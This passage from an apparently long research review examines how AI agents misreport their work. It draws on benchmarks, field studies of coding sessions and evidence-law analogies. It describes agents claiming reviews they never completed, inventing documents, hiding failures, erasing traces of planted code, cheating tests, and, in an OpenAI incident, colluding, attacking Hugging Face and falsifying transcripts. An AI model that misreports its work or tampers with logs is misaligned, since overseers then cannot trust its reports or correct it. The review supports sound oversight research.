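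| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
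| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of completeness, but two-thirds of its reports on incomplete runs didn't mention what was missing. A company that counted only the false claims would think the model was much more candid than it was.

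In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of the payments software's 221 files and wrote that it had read all of them, "not a sample". GPT-5.6-terra accurately said it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't mention that 85 of them had never reached its context.

The sorting of reports depends on the judge, though the file counts don't. When Smyth and colleagues had the judge classify every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict each time for 91.1% of them. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since the judge could misread a phrase the same way eight times. When its verdicts varied, they differed mostly over whether a report had claimed completeness or merely failed to mention the gap.

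The percentages describe only demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims, and they refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Overclaims also happen outside the laboratory. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. Claude Code reported that all 80 were done but had opened only 11. One second-hand story can't show how common this is, and records of ordinary use are a better guide.

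### Admitted gaps and missed defects

In 152 runs, the agent admitted the gap in its review when asked only to describe the review's scope. Some admissions were precise enough to act on. Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A company could send those 113 to another reviewer, but would have no reason to if the agent had falsely claimed to have read everything.

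An admission doesn't mean the rest of the review was good. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection, and in runs where the agent admitted a gap, it missed 76.8% of them. The figure was 58.2% where the agent overclaimed, 42.0% where it left the gap unmentioned, and 32.4% where it touched every file. Admissions were most common in the proof review, where the defects were also hard to detect, which helps explain the 76.8% figure. Differences between the scenarios may also partly explain why overclaiming runs missed more defects than complete ones.

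Still, reading mattered. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had reached their context, and only 1.8% otherwise. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent reviewed a file properly should therefore ask for more than proof that it opened the file.

The judge saw only incomplete runs, so the experiment can't show how often agents report gaps that don't exist. Such a mistake would usually do less harm than a false claim of completeness, because the company would only check some files twice.

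### What happened when agents had to delegate

Smyth and colleagues then tested whether subagents would help. In 1,200 further runs, they gave three Claude models and three GPT models the same five scenarios, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
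| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete runs with an undisclosed gap or false claim of completeness | 80.7% | 93.8% |

When agents delegated to subagents, they completed far more reviews, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But when a review was incomplete, they were even less likely to disclose it. Assuming no complete run wrongly reported a gap, a report that mentioned no gap came from a complete review 48% of the time without subagents and 69% of the time with them.

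The experiment doesn't show why admissions became rarer. The main agent may have overlooked the remaining gaps because they were small. It may also have trusted its subagents too readily. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### Broken tools and missing files

An agent that skips files could have read them. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, instead studied agents that could not do what the user asked. They wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and obstructed each one. They called it "upward deception" when

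Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the final report and τ is the record of what the agent did. The function Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the formula describes a failed run whose report makes it look successful. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

| Obstruction | What the researchers counted | Average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
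| No working tool to read the file | An answer with no mention of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacks the necessary information | An answer with no mention of the problem | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| File is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Undisclosed use of the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| No tool to download a document | No mention of the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The document doesn't exist | No mention of the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

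On average, in 45% of cases where the requested document didn't exist, agents wrote a fake one and saved it without any hint that it was synthetic. An end-state check that looked only for a file with the right name would have passed these runs.

The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the averages are weak evidence about current ones. The effects of changing the instructions are more useful. Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of answers that didn't mention the failure fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. An agent told to reply with a single letter has nowhere to put a warning, so some of the apparent deception came from the instructions. A company that needs reports in a fixed format should include a field for problems.

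Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still concealed the problem in 25–50% of cases. The conference version of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. With the reporting tool, unreported failures to read a file fell from 92.5% to 25%, but unreported failures caused by a missing download tool fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%.

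### Failed tasks that agents reported as successes

Researchers can also reuse existing tests that check the final state of a database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents had to change flights, process returns or fix phone problems. Agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani used key phrases in the closing message to sort these into 616 false successes, where the agent said something like "your refund has been processed", 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

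This method could count a literally true statement as a false success, so a false success is not quite the same as an overclaim. For example, an agent might cancel the right booking and truthfully report that it did so successfully, but leave the final state wrong by refunding the wrong amount.

False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail conversations, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check and change the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the result. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, since telecoms was the only setting of this kind and may differ in other ways.

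In AppWorld, a set of tasks with email, shopping and other personal apps, agents wrote "success" or "fail" to a database when they finished. In 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success". This is not a general rate of false reports, because Advani excluded two agent designs that always wrote "success" and runs in which the agent wrote nothing, and the models were old ones such as GPT-4o.

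Advani then asked five language models to pick out the false successes in the customer-service conversations, and none did it well. The best model had an AUROC of 0.64, meaning it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one about 64% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Giving that model the full task requirements didn't help. The models tended to take confident closing language as a sign that the agent had finished.

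A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a company reviewed the 10% of conversations ranked most suspicious, it would catch 72% of false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. In a small test, rewriting honest messages in a confident style changed the classifier's output in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. The classifier can help a company decide which reports to check, but it doesn't corroborate any of them.

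In a much smaller test of agents that operate a web browser, one person gave two models four tasks, ran each combination 20 times, and checked the final page against a condition the agent never saw. In 91 of the 160 runs the agent failed but reported success, and in none of them did it honestly report a failure. Both models passed the login task every time, but on two other tasks each falsely reported success in at least 18 of 20 runs. When the experimenter broke the login session halfway through, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Agents may be more honest about obvious failures than subtle ones, but four tasks and two models are too few to establish this.

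### Code that ran without appearing in the report

An agent can take an unintended action and leave it out of its report. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, using the way the programming language Python finds files. When a program loads a standard component, Python may look first in the folder where it is running. The researchers put a file named after a standard component in the agent's folder. If Python loaded the file, it wrote a marker to the disk and then called the real component, so the agent's data-processing task continued normally. An attacker could use the same method to run harmful code.

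A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. Fifteen models made six attempts each, and the planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. Agents noted some risk during 46 of those 62 trials, but the final report mentioned the security issue in only 13. In at least 33 trials, therefore, the agent noted a risk that its final report left out.

In three of the 13 reports, the agent denied that the planted code had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials. These denials were false, but the agents may have made them honestly, because Python can load the planted file through another component without any command that names it. An overseer who searched the agent's commands for the file's name could make the same mistake.

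The final state of the disk was also misleading. Agents deleted the marker in six trials and overwrote it in four, which removed the visible trace of the planted code. In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been. Only the history of changes showed what had happened. With only six trials per model, comparisons between models are uncertain, although GPT-6 Astra was the only one that never ran the code.

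### Why agents overclaim

One explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. A grader that sees only a convincing summary can't tell whether the work was done, and may give a lower score to a report that admits a gap. A model trained on those scores would learn to claim completion. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. Developers then trained models to be concise to reduce costs, which could lead the models to do less than the user asked. That might explain the skipped files, though not the claims to have read them.

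Smyth and colleagues also suggest that a model could learn the wrong goal even if its graders made no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it reported, it would earn the same reward whether it had learned to finish tasks or only to say it had finished them. The difference would appear only later, when tasks were long enough to give the model a reason to skip the work.

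Both explanations predict more overclaiming when a task takes more work, and the evidence is mixed. OverclaimBench produced overclaims reliably only with large collections, which fits the prediction. In AppWorld, however, false successes made up 88.2% of the failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. This doesn't refute the prediction, because an agent that fails an easy task may be especially likely to have missed its own mistake.

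Honest error explains some cases better. In the browser experiments, an agent logged in, clicked the "Logout" link, and then reported that the "Login" link on the new page showed it was logged in. In the proof review, models that approved a faulty proof often restated the faulty step in its correct form, possibly because they matched it to a familiar argument without checking the step as written. Guo and colleagues add that agents may treat a brief error message as a minor problem they can work around.

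But honest error probably does not explain most of the overclaims in OverclaimBench. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed completeness about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents had lost track of a few files, the false claims should have been concentrated in nearly complete reviews. In some of Guo and colleagues' runs, the log showed that a search had found no drug dose, and the agent then gave a specific one. Their models also reported more failures when told to, which suggests that they often had the information needed to report them.

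None of this evidence establishes intent. A log can show that an error message reached a model, but not that the model meant to hide it. Intent still matters when a company chooses a remedy, because asking an agent to check its work again may correct an honest mistake, but an agent that has learned to look successful may just produce a more convincing report.

### Training models to admit failure

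OpenAI has tested the reward explanation more directly by changing how it trains models. Its o3 model, released in 2025, sometimes reported actions it hadn't taken or tasks it hadn't completed. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, that models may learn to do this because attempts that fool a grader earn high rewards. It trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

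On coding tasks with an obstacle, 47% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 17% of GPT-5's. The rates were 61% and 11% with broken browsing tools, and 87% and 9% on questions about missing images. These results show that training can make reports more honest. They don't prove that rewards caused the original deception, because rewarding honesty could also reduce deception that had another cause.

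The improvement didn't extend to every kind of obstacle. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always disclosed that a document didn't exist, but failed to report an unreadable file in 62.5% of cases and a missing download tool in 72.5%.

Results for the later GPT-5.6 models are also mixed. OpenAI simulated how the Sol version would respond in past ChatGPT conversations and estimated that it would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI used the simulation to estimate known rates of misbehaviour, the results were typically off by a factor of 1.5. While using Sol internally, OpenAI also found that the model had changed a research draft to include a false claim that an equation had been computed and verified. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent evaluator, caught Sol cheating on software tests more often than any other publicly tested model.

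In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 45.2%. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3 for comparison, so these results don't show that OpenAI's training failed. The tasks also differed, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for admitting when it couldn't finish a task, while these models could have read the remaining files. A model that learns to report an obstacle may not learn to report that it stopped early.

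Newer models are harder to test because they more often suspect that they are being evaluated. In a simulation based on over 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, warned that because of this suspicion, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

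A broken tool or a planted file can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. Some agents in Yang and colleagues' trials looked for signs of an evaluation, and one suggested that the planted file was a trap. A long, ordinary file review is less conspicuous, and Smyth and colleagues avoided exam-like wording and follow-up questioning. If models overclaim less when they suspect a test, OverclaimBench understates how often they do it. A company could estimate the rate for its own agents by picking finished jobs at random and comparing the reports with records that the agents can no longer change.

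## Reports and logs from real users' sessions

Researchers have used logs that developers chose to publish to study what agents report after ordinary work. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who installed a tool that saves the conversation and the agent's tool calls. Because the requests come from real work, researchers don't have a correct result defined in advance, as they do when they design a laboratory test. They have to work out from the log what each agent did.

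### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions with 355,942 tool calls. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report, split it into separate claims, and looked for the tool call that each claim described. Their measure of omission is the share of tool calls that no claim matched:

Omission = 1 − (tool calls matched by a claim) / (all tool calls)

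Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls during a database migration. It reads six files, edits a script, and runs the backup, the migration and the tests. If its report mentions only the backup, the migration and the tests, omission is 0.7. Omission averaged 0.906 in the real sessions, so the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

To measure recoverability, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They compared this list with the log using an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls if the list misses actions or includes extra ones. The average was 0.20, so the model could recover little of the log's content from the report alone. People might do better or worse than the model.

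The method overstates how much reports omit. Each claim could match only one tool call, so "I updated all seven files" would count as a single action. The median session had 59 tool calls and the median report had four claims. With those numbers, a report can't score below 0.93 for omission, however candid it is. The study also compared the agent's last message with the log of the whole session, though that message may answer only the developer's final request.

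### When an omission misleads

An agent's summary is misleading when it omits a fact that would change the overseer's decision. An overseer deciding whether to release new software would usually need to know about a failed test, an unfinished part of the task or a deleted table, but doesn't need a list of every file the agent opened.

The omission score counts a deleted table and an opened file equally. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 tool calls matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, so agents could report all of them without making their messages much longer. A high score is also a poor warning sign, because omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

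In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues used "omission" only for an undisclosed gap in the requested review. They found that 27.5% of incomplete reviews were misleadingly silent about such a gap, whereas the 0.906 figure mostly reflects brevity.

A company that penalised only false claims would encourage agents to leave more out. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported adding a pop-up explanation to seven places in an application. At one of them, a button, it had added only preparatory code. A good correction would still list the places it had updated and say that the button was unfinished. Deleting the whole claim would also remove the error, but the developer would not learn about the completed work.

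### Reports that drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what an agent planned instead of what it did. They reduced the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) to sequences of action types, then found the longest common subsequence (LCS) of each pair, which is the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan, and repair measures whether the report is closer to the plan than to the log:

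Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

The vertical bars stand for the number of steps in a sequence. Suppose an agent plans to edit a script and run it, but instead reads the script and runs it unchanged. It then reports, "I updated the script and ran it." Half of the planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 0.5. All of the report matches the plan and half of it matches the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

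Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair score was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the score rose as agents diverged from their plans (correlation 0.55), and where they diverged most, reports did resemble the plan more. The lengths of the plan, log and report explained little of this.

The definitions account for some of the rise. If an agent follows its plan exactly, every planned step appears in the log in the same order. Anything the report shares with the plan is then in the log too, so repair can be positive only when divergence is. A positive repair score also doesn't prove that a report is false, because the method distinguishes actions only by type, and running a test and running a deletion both count as "execute".

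### A model judge that accepted too many claims

Some reports contained claims that the log didn't support. In one session an agent wrote "All tests pass", but the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files. Another agent said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push. A third announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), though it had only inspected existing records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that each agent may have believed it had reached the result it described.

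To find out how common such claims were, the researchers used simple rules to settle 45% of the claims, for instance by finding a named file in the log. A language model judged most of the others. To test the model, they had 99 of the claims it judged coded by hand, without showing the coders its verdicts.

| Hand coding | Model said supported | Model said unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
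| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human coder agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the human rejected.

The human found support for 36% of all the claims and for 44% of those the model had called supported, so the model's approval added very little. Its objections were more useful, since the human found support for only 21% of the claims it had called unsupported.

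The researchers stratified the sample by verdict, drawing claims from each of the model's verdict categories instead of at random from the whole set. The 36% therefore depends on how many claims they drew from each category. If the model had approved 90% of the whole set, with approvals and objections as reliable as in the sample, 42% of all claims would have had support, and only slightly more of the approved claims, 44%.

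The human verdicts were uncertain too. When an earlier round of coding allowed "partial" as an answer, 77% of the judgements were "partial", so some of the later yes-or-no answers must have been close calls. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims, which they regard as a lower bound because the model was so lenient. The omission result still holds, because a lenient judge matches more actions to claims and so can only understate omission.

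### What a closer reading of reports found

Yang and colleagues took a stricter approach with the same collection. They picked sessions at random, chose one report from each, and compared the 435 reports with the records made before them. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. A claim was "unfaithful" if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than they established. A claim that a button works, for example, didn't count as unfaithful just because it was untested. Even so, 162 reports (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained several.

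They then gave GPT-6 Astra a checklist of common reporting errors and asked it to find unfaithful claims in 409 of the reports. Their published accuracy rates imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims it checked were unfaithful, and that it caught 421 of these and wrongly flagged 42 others. Without the checklist, it caught 289 and wrongly flagged 78.

Faithful claims were 7.5 times as likely as unfaithful ones to pass the full procedure. This ratio was 2.4 without the checklist, and about 1.4 for an approval in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample. The last figure isn't a fair comparison, because their judge received only the claims that simple rules couldn't settle. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

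To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Because agents sometimes admit to errors they didn't make, the researchers checked each claim against the records and set aside 56 others that the records couldn't settle. In 69% of the 339 claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13 (3.8%) misreported whether or when an action happened, or what it changed.

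Agents had often done real work before making a false statement. One reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but its result came from the previous version. Another agent had to give every table in a database the same indexes. It announced "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, but its code skipped the indexes for some tables.

Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time (median 5.6 minutes). The recorded time excludes gaps when the developer was reading, testing or typing, so the total time the developer spent is unknown.

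### Comparing descriptions with the code

The description of a pull request is also a report, and anyone can compare it with the changed files. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) did this for 23,247 pull requests by five agents and flagged only 1.7% as clearly inconsistent. Their automatic score is based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions were edited, and whether its wording suits the type of task. The score can detect that an agent claimed to add tests but changed no test file, but not that the tests fail, which helps explain why 1.7% is so far below 37%. It also found only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample.

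The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45%, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22% it left out significant ones. Reviewers accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. They may have noticed the mismatch, or the code may have been worse.

In a much smaller study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) re-verified all ten announcements of completed code fixes that they found in 179 broadcasts on their own multi-agent platform up to October 12, 2026. For four of the ten, the code was not in the announced location. Lei and Lei conclude that nobody should trust such announcements without checking.

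The details don't support a 40% rate of invented fixes. In two of the four failures, the code was in a different file. In a third, it was in a file with the right name but in a folder outside the search. In the fourth, the code was within the search area, and the authors couldn't reproduce their original verdict. They also required each file to have changed at or after the time of the announcement, so an honest announcement of an earlier fix could fail. The paper calls the announcing account an agent but discloses that the human author operated it. The study is better evidence that reports can misstate where a fix is than that agents invent fixes. The authors never ran the code, so finding it doesn't show that it works.

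### What complaints and incident lists leave out

The largest study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), searched 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, so it relies on developers to notice problems. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second check kept 16,118. Of these, 22.6% involved an inaccurate report by the agent. In one example, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were done, but the developer then got an error because a database column was missing.

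The 22.6% is a share of complaints, not of reports or sessions. It leaves out false claims that developers corrected without complaining and those they never discovered, such as a claim about a backup that nobody has needed yet.

Other figures in the study also depend on user complaints. When the outcome was visible, the agent had corrected the problem without a complaint only 3% of the time. Agents may correct themselves more often than that, because an error an agent fixes unprompted seldom draws the complaint that would put it in the sample. The share of complaints about inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but Tang and colleagues also found that problems of all kinds became less frequent per message. The rise wasn't statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone.

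Public bug reports describe more serious problems than Tang and colleagues found in users' sessions, where 90.5% of problems caused only extra effort and lost trust. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 public bug reports and confirmed 547 safety failures, rating 60% of them high or critical in severity. People complain about small annoyances in conversation, but are more likely to file a public report about something serious. In one such report, an agent changed a configuration file after its user had forbidden it to modify existing code. It then claimed that it had reversed the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, although there were some.

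METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective still. It lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, in which staff found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those that seemed most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies shared two anonymously. Anthropic may appear so often because it publishes so much. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived somebody, but cases selected this way can't show how often that happens in ordinary work.

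METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But an agent that successfully erased its traces would be the least likely to appear on the list, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. In a later case that Smyth and colleagues cite, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

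### How the sessions compare with laboratory tests

Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 36% of all OverclaimBench runs, and 37% of the reports Yang and colleagues sampled contained an unfaithful claim. The figures are similar only by coincidence, because OverclaimBench counted one kind of false claim on unusually long reviews, while Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim in a report, even a wrong number of items on a to-do list.

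Laboratory tests are better at exposing invented actions, and users' complaints are better at exposing results that don't work. Most false claims in OverclaimBench were about actions, such as reading files the agent never opened, but hardly any of the claims that real users challenged were about actions. Agents may still often invent actions in ordinary work without users noticing. A developer will object when a web page still fails but has no reason to question the statement "I reviewed all 240 files."

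The field studies share data, so they corroborate one another less than independent studies would. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat, the collection the other two session studies used, and Yang and colleagues drew their 339 challenged claims from Tang and colleagues' list. The developers in SWE-chat had all agreed to publish their logs, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses that Tang and colleagues annotated from that collection. Those sessions date from April 2026 or earlier, so the accuracy of newer models' reports may differ.

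A company that judges its agents by the complaints it receives will miss the same kind of error. It would hear quickly about a migration that broke the website, but it could go a year without a complaint about missing database backups, even if half of the backups its agents reported making didn't exist.

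## When a tool-use log counts as a second source

Most research on agents' reports uses the tool-use log as ground truth and looks for reports that differ from it. That is reasonable if the harness writes the log and the agent has neither the means nor a reason to change it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI had both, and some of them falsified entries in their own transcripts. Courts have long had rules for when to trust a record that nobody can cross-examine, and those rules are a useful starting point.

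### Business records

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records if someone with knowledge of the event supplied the information at or near the time, and the business makes and keeps such records as a regular practice. A qualified witness has to confirm this in court or in a written certificate. The judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or preparation is untrustworthy. A business relies on routine records to pay staff and bill customers, so it has a reason to get them right and a good chance of noticing mistakes.

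In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to extend the business records exception to a railway's accident report. Two days after a fatal collision at a level crossing, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railway official and a representative of the state regulator. He died before the trial, and the railway offered the statement as evidence. Justice Douglas held that even if the railway collected such statements routinely, their main use was "in litigating, not in railroading". The engineer and his employer both had reason to present the accident favourably.

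An agent writes its final report for whoever will judge the work. The tool-use log is a routine record that the harness produces on every run, and the agent needs the results in it to choose its next step. But if the agent believes that someone will grade it on the log, it has a reason to make the log look good too.

A routine record can also contain an unreliable statement by somebody else. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court excluded a police report on a fatal collision because the officer had not seen it and had written down what bystanders told him. Unlike the officer, the bystanders had no duty to report accurately. Similarly, if a harness faithfully records the agent's message "backup complete", the log is evidence that the agent sent the message, but it doesn't corroborate that the backup finished.

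Federal courts also let a party prove that something did not happen by showing that a regularly kept record has no entry for it. A log can support an agent's claim that "I touched no other tables" in the same way, if the harness would have recorded any command that touched them.

### Machine records and proposed Rule 707

The hearsay rule covers statements by people, so federal courts generally don't apply it to readings that a machine produces automatically. The party offering such a record must still authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can do this by describing the process that produced the record and showing that the process produces an accurate result. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to do so in a written certificate. A useful certificate for an agent's log would name the program that wrote the log, list who could change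 it, and state what the program leaves out.

An authentic record can still be wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses an October 2025 memo to the federal rule-makers, which addressed the complaint that the rule confuses authentication with reliability. According to the memo, repealing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if a human witness would have to be an expert to say the same thing. A log entry showing that a command ran at 14:05 would not normally need to pass that test, but an AI model's conclusion that the command caused a loss of data probably would.

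The proposal has stalled. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the existing rule on experts already covered AI evidence. The American Bar Association also called the new rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The committee declined to advance the proposal in May 2026, and in June its parent committee sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials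 as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing evidence rules handle most AI evidence well. However, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

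Until 2000, a prosecutor in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as burdensome and poor at exposing subtle errors. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine is working unless there is evidence that it isn't.

At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches and had to repay shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Seema Misra blamed the software at her trial in 2010, but the jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

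A defendant needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it. A sub-postmaster could see the shortfall on the screen but not the error that caused it. In 2019, after more than 500 sub-postmasters sued, Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch records remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

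Reform of the presumption itself has been slower. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it, and it was still law when the call for evidence closed in April. Bringing back the old requirement for every computer record would burden cases that depend on text messages or breath tests, so the ministry asked whether stricter rules should cover only software-generated evidence, and how to define such evidence.

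A company that presumes its agents' logs are right could repeat the injustice on a smaller scale. If a customer says an agent cancelled her order but the log contains no cancellation, the company should have to show that the logging program works, because it can inspect the program for faults and she can't.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

The OpenAI agents that falsified their transcripts were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 did so between July 8 and July 13. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

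OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce flags without completing the tasks. They expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, although OpenAI was not running such a check. As in *Palmer*, they expected somebody to judge them by the record, and at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with it.

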